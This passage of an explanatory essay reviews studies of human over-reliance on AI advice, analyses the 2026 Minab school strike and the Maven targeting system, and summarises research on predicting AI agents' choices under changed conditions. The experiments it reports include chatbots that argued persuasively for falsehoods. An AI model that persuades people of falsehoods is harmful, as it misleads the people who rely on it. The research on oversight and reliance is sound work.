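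A sepsis score gives a doctor a result without an argument for it, so some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposed answer. Far fewer followed it (17%, compared with 42% for conversations), but feedback mattered here too. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

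Students relied heavily on the chatbot at first, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust the chatbot more as it proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, chatbots persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% against 65%).

### Noticing errors without acting on them

After the experiment without feedback, the students rated how often their chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the chatbot that was always right an average of 3.0, and the other two 4.0. They had apparently noticed some difference, yet in the last conversation they followed the chatbot that was always wrong as often as the one that was always right. A hospital that surveyed its staff about their trust in a system could therefore get a misleading idea of how much they rely on it.

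Jones and colleagues suggest that the students' suspicion may have been too weak to affect their behaviour. Alternatively, the students may have judged the adviser's accuracy afterwards by how often they had followed its advice.

The students were better at spotting false claims on subjects they felt sure about. The first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record, covered questions they had answered with high confidence. In that conversation, the chatbot persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students felt least sure about, which are the kind people usually want advice on, arguments for the truth were no more persuasive than arguments for a falsehood.

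### Judging a model by agreement

People who get no feedback can still compare a model's answers with their own. Jones and colleagues kept this comparison from helping by having the chatbot agree with each student on exactly half of the first four questions. Lu and Yin (2021) studied the effect of agreement directly in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*.

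In one experiment, 301 crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) predicted whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. A pilot study had identified 20 cases on which people felt confident and mostly gave the same answer. That answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six.

Each worker saw one of three models, and all three were right in 14 of the 20 cases. One always gave the popular answer, so it made the same six mistakes as most people. Another gave the popular answer only eight times, but it was right in all six cases that most people got wrong.

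The workers then judged ten harder cases, on which all the models gave identical predictions. Those who had seen the model that always agreed with the majority were more likely to switch from their own prediction to the model's than those who had seen the model that agreed least. The difference was about half a standard deviation. They also believed their model was more accurate, and they relied on it more whether its predictions were right or wrong. Workers put less trust in the model that agreed least, although it could have corrected the most mistakes.

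Agreement can be a sensible clue. If a person is right with probability *h*, a model is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

If a person and a model make independent errors on questions with two possible answers, a person who is right 80% of the time will agree with a model that is right 90% of the time on 74% of the questions. If the model's accuracy falls to 60%, agreement falls to 56%, so a fall in agreement would be a useful warning.

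But the warning depends on the person's ability. Someone who is right half the time will agree with the model on 50% of cases, however accurate the model is. If the person's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while the model's stays at 90%, agreement drops from 74% to 58%, and the person may wrongly blame the model.

The check fails completely if the person and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model have both learned from past patients that a certain combination of signs means a bacterial infection. They agree on every patient and are right about 90% of them. A new virus then produces the same signs, and both are right about only 60%. They still agree on every patient, so the doctor sees no reason for concern. Their agreement, like that between models that have learned the same shortcut, is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they would make different mistakes.

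### Reliance on unfamiliar cases

In these experiments, the researchers chose which mistakes the AI made. Other studies have used cases that differ from a model's training data, and the model tends to make more mistakes on such cases. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance under covariate shift. Their participants relied on the model more when the data were unfamiliar, where it performed worse, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022).

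A possible explanation is that unfamiliar cases can be hard for people too. Students in the chatbot experiments were easier to persuade when they were less confident in their original answer. If a case is difficult for both the person and the model, the person may rely on the model when its advice is worst.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that the effect of unfamiliar cases depends on the task. In large randomized experiments, participants used AI predictions to judge whether defendants would reoffend or to identify people's professions from short biographies. The researchers compared cases like those in the training data with unfamiliar ones, such as younger defendants when the model had learned from older ones.

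On the two defendant datasets, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions. On the biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, as Chiang and Yin's result would suggest. People may therefore become either more or less cautious after a shift.

On familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to be less accurate than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller, and in the task involving defendants, people with advice occasionally did slightly better than the AI. This suggests that human judgement contributes more when the data are new to the model, but a smaller gap does not mean that decisions have improved. If the AI's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, and the accuracy of people using it falls from 75% to 64%, the gap shrinks from five points to one even though the decisions are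 much worse.

An organisation could instead use a formula to combine human and AI judgements, but the best formula may also change. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted such formulas to forecasts on some topics and tested them on others. Some formulas performed as well or nearly as well on the new topics, but the relation between human and AI forecasts varied between topics in ways that were hard to anticipate.

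### Sixteen rounds of feedback

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested whether more feedback would give people an accurate picture of an AI. They had 203 crowdworkers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and their partner's. The partner was either an AI or another person, and the researchers matched the AI and human partners for accuracy on each topic.

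A third of the workers never saw the real scores. On average, they expected an AI to get 3.0 more answers right than they did themselves, and a human partner 0.8 more. The other workers saw the real scores after each set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. For the less accurate partners, the difference was about 0.2 points.

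An overestimate of 0.6 points out of 12 is modest. The workers also expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, which is more worrying for anyone facing a distribution shift. After a first round with one of the less accurate AIs, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had underestimated it on mathematics and video games. People with this expectation will be slow to suspect that an AI does well on one kind of case and badly on another.

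The experiment measured people's beliefs rather than their reliance, since the workers had no advice to follow. The partners' general accuracy also stayed the same, so it is unclear how quickly people would have noticed a decline after forming a settled opinion.

### Showing an accuracy figure

One remedy is to tell people how accurate the system is. Lu and Yin repeated their speed-dating experiment with 466 new workers and, after the first 20 cases, told each worker that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. The workers' reliance on the model no longer clearly depended on how often it had agreed with them. Workers who were told 80% followed the model more than those who were told 50%.

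Showing people a system's past accuracy removes one source of error but makes them dependent on that score. In the last ten cases of one experiment, every model gave the same predictions, so workers who had seen an accuracy of 80% and workers who had seen 50% received equally good advice, yet they treated it differently. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) similarly found that trust depends on both the accuracy people are told and the accuracy they observe. After the data shift, an old figure of 95% could lead a doctor to ignore well-founded doubts.

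### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's advice are meant to help people judge each piece of advice separately, but they often make people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined several kinds of input. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of input, explanations, or both. People followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions.

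This improvement came from following the AI more often. The additions did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Across all groups, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of the rejected advice was correct. The published figures imply that the AI was right in roughly 75% of trials, so participants would have done better by always following it.

An explanation that makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often can become harmful when the data change. If it raises both rates by five percentage points and the AI is right 75% of the time, the share of right decisions on yes-or-no questions rises by 5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2.5 points. If the AI's accuracy falls to 40%, the same explanation lowers that share by one point, a harm that a test on the original data would not have shown.

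Liu and colleagues let some participants change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. When the predictions were about defendants, participants with these interactive explanations were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but their decisions did not improve. They were more likely to fixate on characteristics such as age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. The explanations seem to have raised participants' opinion of the AI more than they improved participants' ability to judge it.

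Explanations can help if they make errors easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when checking the advice is easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which counter-explanations, which give reasons the AI might be wrong, reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations.

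Training users has mixed results too. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions and AI advice. Some also received a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. The tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves judge their ability better, but their use of the advice improved only slightly, possibly by chance. People who had underestimated themselves used the advice significantly worse after the tutorial. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that the tutorial may have made this group feel superior to the AI.

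### Confidence scores

A system could also tell its user when a case is unlike its training data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) turned this information into a confidence score from 0 to 100 for AI tests based on skin photographs, lung sounds or recordings of movement. They showed 192 crowdworkers 24 hypothetical results each, half of them with the score.

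The score clearly affected how much people said they trusted a result (effect size 0.39) and had a smaller effect on whether they were willing to make a medical decision based on it (0.18). Even the second measure is only a stated intention. The workers knew the data were not their own, and their answers had no consequences.

The score also depends on a detector that can miss shifts that reduce the test's accuracy. When the researchers gave the skin test pictures of faces and everyday objects, the two better detectors flagged at least 95% of them. On another collection of skin photographs, the test's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but these detectors flagged only 10% and 26% of the pictures. Every picture that a detector accepted as familiar received a score of at least 90, so most of these photographs would have appeared with high confidence. A user can probably tell without help that a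 picture of a face does not belong in a skin-cancer test, but not that a skin photograph comes from an unfamiliar source.

### Warnings about unusual cases

*Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that warnings help. In its online experiments, people could adjust an algorithm's numerical predictions, which needed larger corrections in unusual cases than in ordinary ones. People's corrections differed too little between the two. For example, if the predictions are 2 units too low in ordinary cases and 20 too low in unusual ones, someone who always adds 10 will be 8 too high in ordinary cases and 10 too low in unusual ones.

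Participants who saw both ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35%, an endorsement on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If errors in the second experiment started as large as in the first, people who received both messages would still have been about 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case. A third experiment found that the messages also helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

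These results record what people did, so they are better evidence of reliance than ratings of trust are. But the messages depend on a case's features, which a pure concept shift does not change. When a new disease resembles an old one, the system may mark the case as ordinary and make the doctor more likely to accept advice that is now wrong.

General warnings may also affect what people believe more than what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* draws this conclusion from an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. One group saw a permanent reminder not to rely too much on the AI. Another got advice that only implied the answer and had to work it out. Making advice harder to use in this way can reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad.

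More specific information seems to work better. According to He and colleagues, Chiang and Yin used a short lesson explaining that a model may perform differently on different data, and this reduced people's over-reliance on the model when the data were unfamiliar. Someone has to know about the problem in time to teach the lesson.

Lai and colleagues had 240 crowdworkers decide in advance when to trust a model that flagged toxic online comments. The crowdworkers looked at how the model classified comments and chose keywords for which its classifications seemed reliable. The model could then flag only comments that contained one of these words. This increased the share of flagged comments that really were toxic, even for a model trained on data from elsewhere, so people had found some of the cases in which the model was more reliable. However, that model did worse than a simple list of banned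 words without any AI.

### What is known about experts

Most of these findings come from students or crowdworkers who spent minutes on a task with little at stake. In the first chatbot experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. A doctor who uses one system for years has more knowledge and more at stake, and may learn how the system tends to behave.

The evidence on experts is not very reassuring. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may discount an algorithm's advice more than lay people do. This would protect them from a failing system but lose them good advice from a working one, unless they knew which advice to reject. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its bail recommendations, and most made choices no better than random. In Dane County,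 by contrast, following the tool's recommendations more often would probably not have helped. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports that Alex Moehring also had disappointing results when giving AI to radiologists.

These studies show that experts can use advice badly, but they did not test whether experts notice when a system becomes less accurate. An experiment to test this would have to change the data partway through and record when the experts changed their behaviour. Until someone runs one with doctors or military analysts, the assumption that their oversight will catch a failing system has little direct support.

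Experienced users can notice some failures. Lai and colleagues tested a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported toxic comments to the volunteer moderators. The moderators asked the researchers to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments. They could check each report within seconds by reading the comment. A judge who sets bail or an analyst who approves a military target usually has to decide without such feedback.

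## The Maven targeting system and the strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had used the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir, to help draw up its targets. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and the military's targeting database still listed it as a naval facility. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so what is publicly known comes largely from anonymous officials, satellite images and traces of the school online.

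### What Maven does

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven combines more than 150 streams of data into a single picture for commanders. Military Times lists satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals among them. The software classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. A commander then decides whether to attack.

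Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, but reports differ on what they do. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for striking them.

Maven saves a great deal of time. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in minutes. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

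Checking targets did not speed up at the same rate. If one analyst needs an hour to compare a target's file with recent images and public information, 25 analysts need a 40-hour week to check 1,000 targets. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. At an hour per target, ten people would have needed two and a half weeks, and one person nearly six months. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says planners had a matter of days.

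### How a school stayed on the target list

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and the newspaper's later article on the kill chain, both based on Bloomberg's reporting, give the fullest account of the records. Set beside what happened on the ground, it looks like this:

| Period | At the site | In the American records |
|---|---|---|
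| 2013–2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the base | The site is listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No change |
| 2019 | The school is open | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool that is not linked to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | The school is still open | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the database |
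| February 2026 | Pupils are at school | Staff feed the old listing into Maven, and the site emerges as a recommended target for the first day |

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, warned in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Centcom officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the Los Angeles Times, the same newspaper also found that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years.

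Better information was easy to find. The school had a website and had been active online for years, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard. Albergotti writes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

After Maven recommended the site, it still had to go through review, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. Nobody from the civilian harm team looked at the site. Commanders can also order target vetting, an extra check of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", but it remains unclear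 whether anyone ordered it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

A series of reviews protects well only if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If each of four reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting the error, it would get past all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But if all four look up the same record and the record is wrong, the later reviews add little to the first. The 2019 analyst had independent evidence from images, but it never reached the people who approved the strike.

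Some of this account may still be wrong. Early sources gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) two other explanations. One said that the building had been listed as a factory, and another said that an arms depot in the same area was a target. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This doesn't rule out an outdated record, since a commander's presence would be more plausible at a naval facility than at a primary school. The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which makes it unlikely that a missile aimed at the neighbouring base went astray.

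### What staff expected Maven to notice

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI. Some had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know where that expectation came from.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

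Both accounts can be true. Maven may have done everything its contract required while the people using it believed that it did more. In that case, they misjudged its competence by being wrong about which task it performed, whereas users in most laboratory studies of over-reliance overestimate how often an adviser is right. A more accurate score for recognising vehicles or ranking targets would not have corrected this mistake, because such scores do not measure whether the software detects old records.

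The mistake matters because staff will treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a file is current. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target files are out of date. If the software catches 80% of outdated files and never flags a current one, it flags 40 and leaves 960, of which ten are out of date. A file without a flag then has about a 1% chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't check for outdated files at all, no file is flagged and the chance is still 5%. Staff who wrongly believe the software is making this check will underestimate the risk for every target by a factor of about five.

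Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compiled the target lists for failing to notice changes in satellite images or failing to record what they knew. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

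That is convincing about where the error began. The wrong label was years older than the war, and armed forces have killed civilians through mistaken identity without any such software. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and O'Connor points out that investigators blamed human error. But the origin of the error doesn't explain why nobody caught it. Albergotti wrote in March, before officials described the investigation in September. Those officials named over-reliance on AI as one cause among several, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts. Faster planning also let the military attack more sites before anyone had rechecked them. It is impossible to tell from what has come out so far whether slower planners would have left the school off the first day's list.

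### When the world changes and the record does not

Most of the changes described so far eventually altered the data that a system received, as when new patients arrived with different symptoms or laboratory results went missing. In Minab, the input stayed the same. The database still listed the building as a naval facility in 2026, as it had in 2012, although the building had become a school.

For software that reads the database, this has the same effect as a pure concept shift, so no monitor of incoming data would have raised an alarm.

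The remedy, however, is different. When a new disease produces the symptoms of an old one, developers need new cases with known outcomes before they can correct their model. Schools had not changed in this way. They still have playgrounds and painted walls, so a person, and probably an image model, could have classified the site correctly from a recent photograph. The military needed new data about the site, which retraining on the old entry could not have provided.

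One item in the file could have served as a warning, namely its date. Suppose that 1% of listed sites change their use each year. After seven years, the share that has changed is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%,

or 68 sites in every 1,000. If only 0.1% change each year, about seven sites in 1,000 will be wrong. The real rate is not public, but planners can make this calculation before a war begins, without knowing which entries are wrong. Hospitals can use the lateness of a blood result in much the same way.

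When most entries are old, a rule that flags every old entry will flag too many to check. In the mid-2010s, some American targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years out of date, according to the Los Angeles Times. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. An age limit would therefore have flagged far more sites than staff could have rechecked in the last days of February. But it would at least have forced commanders to choose between striking fewer targets and knowingly striking some that nobody had rechecked.

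### The 60% figure

Articles about the strike often mention that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. Military Times compares this figure with 84% for human analysts, and adds that Maven's rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It cites Pentagon data published in a 2024 Bloomberg report. That report was probably the magazine article for which Manson watched an unclassified demonstration of Maven at the army's 18th Airborne Corps. She dates the visit to about 2023 in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

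The measurement was therefore at least a year old when the war began, and probably more than two. Palantir and the Pentagon may have improved the image recognition since then, or started using it in places where it does worse. Military Times also doesn't report what the objects were, how many images the testers used, or whether a missed object counted as an error in the same way as a wrong label.

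Even an up-to-date accuracy figure would be of little help in understanding the Minab strike, because it measures how well Maven finds and names objects in images, and the school came from a list of fixed sites that people had compiled over many years. Albergotti reports that the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Even if Maven's image recognition had been right 99% of the time, the database would still have listed a naval facility where the school stood, unless someone had used the software to compare a recent image with the database entry.

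The gap in accuracy between good and bad weather is more informative. Overall accuracy falls when difficult conditions become more common, as with the routine and unusual cases in the earlier worked example. A hospital might encounter such a change by chance, but in a war the people being watched can cause it deliberately by moving their vehicles when it snows.

### Testing a system against an opponent

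Unlike the weather, an enemy can adapt to defeat a prediction. An army that knows or guesses how its enemy finds targets will hide from that method, so the system's cases will shift towards those it handles worst. Its past accuracy then tends to overstate its future accuracy. The more an armed force relies on a system, the more its opponent gains by learning to fool it.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against unhidden targets, and Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed bases may be such targets. The same kind of software could therefore be competent in one war but not in another, or stop being competent as a war goes on.

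Some changes in the data come from the fighting itself. Maven's algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on the project. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine. By the time people have found and labelled thousands of images of a new kind of wreck or camouflage, the enemy may have moved on to another.

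The system's own confidence cannot replace such labels. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the choice of training data.

Nobody had hidden the school in Minab, so none of this explains the strike. An armed force has to deal both with opponents who make new images misleading and with old files that mislead because they are out of date. Testing a system against camouflage will not reveal outdated files, and an armed force that updates its files can still be deceived by new images.

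### Outcomes that nobody confirms

To measure how often it identifies targets correctly, an armed force needs outcome labels, which record what each site actually was. Few are available in war. An image taken after a strike may show that the missile destroyed the building without showing what the building was used for. When planners reject a site, it isn't struck, and nobody learns whether they were right to reject it. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never be discovered, while one that kills more than a hundred children attracts journalists and UN investigators. The mistakes that become public are therefore not representative of all mistakes.

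Even the death toll in Minab is unsettled. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* later cited state media for a figure of 168. In June the Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 dead, about 120 of them children. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 pupils had died, but Reuters could not confirm this. The sources that give a separate figure for children or pupils all put it well over 100, but they differ on how many other people died.

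Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The public and Congress have had to wait much longer for the Pentagon's findings. The investigators submitted their report in April, one person familiar with the investigation told the Los Angeles Times. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force it to do so.

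Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Such checks would need large samples. By the rule of three, even 300 randomly chosen strikes without a misidentified target would be consistent with up to 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets. Investigators would need to check 3,000 strikes and find no errors to lower that limit to 13. The result would come after people had been killed, and it would apply only to that month of the war.

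### Proposals for military decision support

The most direct remedies concern the data. Some targeting experts want the military to link its databases and automatically compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps. In June, the Pentagon introduced a project of this kind that uses AI agents. After the strike, Palantir also updated Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new feature had already caught some anomalies.

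These checks add evidence that doesn't come from the old entry, which the reviewers in February lacked. But the number of anomalies caught doesn't measure competence unless the number missed is also known. Public maps are also open to manipulation, since an army could mark a barracks as a school. Many real schools may not appear on them, so the lack of a match proves little. A match with a public source is still a good reason to stop and investigate.

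The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed continuous certification, in which an armed force's approval of a system depends on repeated assessment instead of a single test before deployment. This suits Maven well because language models are said to have raised its capacity fivefold, and a certificate issued before that change would describe a different product used at a different pace. But frequent renewal helps only if the assessors test the right thing. Monthly image-recognition tests until February 2026 would not have revealed that staff expected the software to detect old files.

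A proposal from the US Army War College suggests judging a system's "fit" when nobody can demonstrate its reliability. For Maven, this could mean asking whether the software suits a particular job, given what it was built to do and the data it has. Commanders could judge this on the first day of a war, before any outcomes exist. Maven plausibly fits the job of putting 150 sources on one screen, but it did not fit the job of finding outdated entries, and a conversation with Palantir might have established that. Judging fit is useful but provides no error rate. A tool may be well suited to recognising tanks and still be wrong about 40% of them, and a commander weighing civilian lives against a military gain needs at least a rough idea of that number.

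The International Committee of the Red Cross insists that such systems should support human judgement in decisions about force, not replace it. The American process formally met this standard, since people reviewed the school's file and a commander kept the final decision, but they lacked time and a second source of information. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but a reviewer who sees a high-confidence label and a consistent file has no particular reason to question the recommendation. Requiring a recent image for every target, and accepting a shorter target list if there are too few analysts to study the images, would support human judgement more than adding another approval.

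Continuous certification and a judgement of fit would work better together than separately. A judgement of fit can rule out jobs for which a system was never designed, and repeated testing can then measure how well it does the rest. The Pentagon could test whether the software detects outdated records without waiting for outcomes. Testers could plant 60 files they know are out of date among genuine ones and count how many the software flags. If it caught all 60, they could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of such files. If such a test had been run before the war and the software had caught none, Centcom's staff would have known that the absence of a flag was no evidence that a file was up to date.

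## Predicting an AI agent's decisions in conditions not yet observed

Planting outdated files would have shown Centcom how Maven handled one problem, but only if somebody had thought of that problem beforehand. For conditions that nobody has foreseen or can reproduce, people have to predict a system's behaviour from what it has done in other conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much can be predicted this way. Their results concern agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. When an agent is an adviser, its actions are its recommendations. These results concern what a system's answers will be, whereas the two-worlds proof concerned how many of its given answers were right.

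### The hidden model and the preference gap

Suppose observers have watched an agent prescribe treatments. They know each patient's blood pressure, treatment and outcome, and the agent chooses well. It must have learned something about what the treatments do, but the observers cannot see what. Bellot and colleagues represent this hidden knowledge as a structural causal model, a set of rules that each calculate one variable from other variables and from unrecorded factors. One rule might determine blood pressure from a patient's fitness, and another might determine recovery from fitness, blood pressure and treatment. To predict what would happen if a drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at the same value, we replace the rule for blood pressure with a constant and keep the other rules unchanged. In this framework, a shift is a change to one or more rules or to the unrecorded factors behind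 them.

The main results rest on three assumptions:

1. In the setting where observers watched the agent, its internal model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision.
2. The agent chooses the decision with the highest average utility in its model. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 that observers can also see.
3. Observers have unlimited data, in which the agent made each possible decision at least some of the time.

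The preference gap between two decisions is the average utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated in the agent's internal model under the new conditions. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the record, observers can rule out the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

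### One record, two opposite choices

In their medical example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. For every 100 patients, observers know how many would recover with each:

| | High blood pressure (40 patients) | Lower blood pressure (60 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with A | 40 | 20 |
| Recover with B | 20 | 20 |

A is the better choice overall, by 60 recoveries to 40. If every patient also takes a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high, nothing changes for the 40 who already had high blood pressure, but nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to treatment when their blood pressure is high.

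Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, 80 patients taking the second drug would recover with A and 20 with B, so the agent prescribes A. In the other, 40 would recover with A and 80 with B, so it prescribes B. Observers could not determine which model the agent has, however much data they collected from the original setting.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when observers know the value at which a variable will be fixed. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the smallest possible gap in favour of A is A's known advantage minus the share of patients nobody has observed in the new state:

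(0.40 − 0.20) − 0.60 = −0.40.

The smallest possible gap is negative and the largest is 0.80, so observers cannot rule out either A or B. If 80 of the original patients had had high blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the smallest gap would have been (0.80 − 0.40) − 0.20 = 0.20, and the agent would certainly have chosen A. With these rates, the choice becomes predictable once more than two-thirds of the observed patients have high blood pressure.

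### When nobody knows how conditions have changed

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent and the observers know only that something has changed how blood pressure arises, no record of the agent's past behaviour can rule out any decision. The gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

Suppose each patient has been observed at only one level of blood pressure. The agent's model might imply that, at the other level, A would cure everyone and B nobody, or the reverse. If the shift moves every patient to the other level, the gap between A and B is 1 or −1, and the record is consistent with either figure. To predict the agent's decision, observers therefore need to know not just which rule has changed but also something about the new rule or its effects.

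In the shifted version of the example, a hospital considers using the agent, developed mainly on young patients, for older ones. Nobody knows why blood pressure differs between the two groups, but the hospital and the agent both know that 90% of the older patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% before. This already excludes the complete swap, which would have produced 60%. For every 100 older patients, the limits for the 90 with high blood pressure follow in four steps:

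1. A failed for none of the 40 patients observed with high blood pressure. Even if it would fail for all 60 others, at least 30 of the 90 would recover.
2. B worked for 20 of those 40. Even if it would work for all 60 others, at most 80 of the 90 would recover.
3. The gap in favour of A is therefore at least (30 − 80) / 90 ≈ −0.56.
4. In the other direction, B could help as few as 10 of the 90, and the general formula allows A to help 100. This gives a gap in favour of B of (10 − 100) / 90 = −1.

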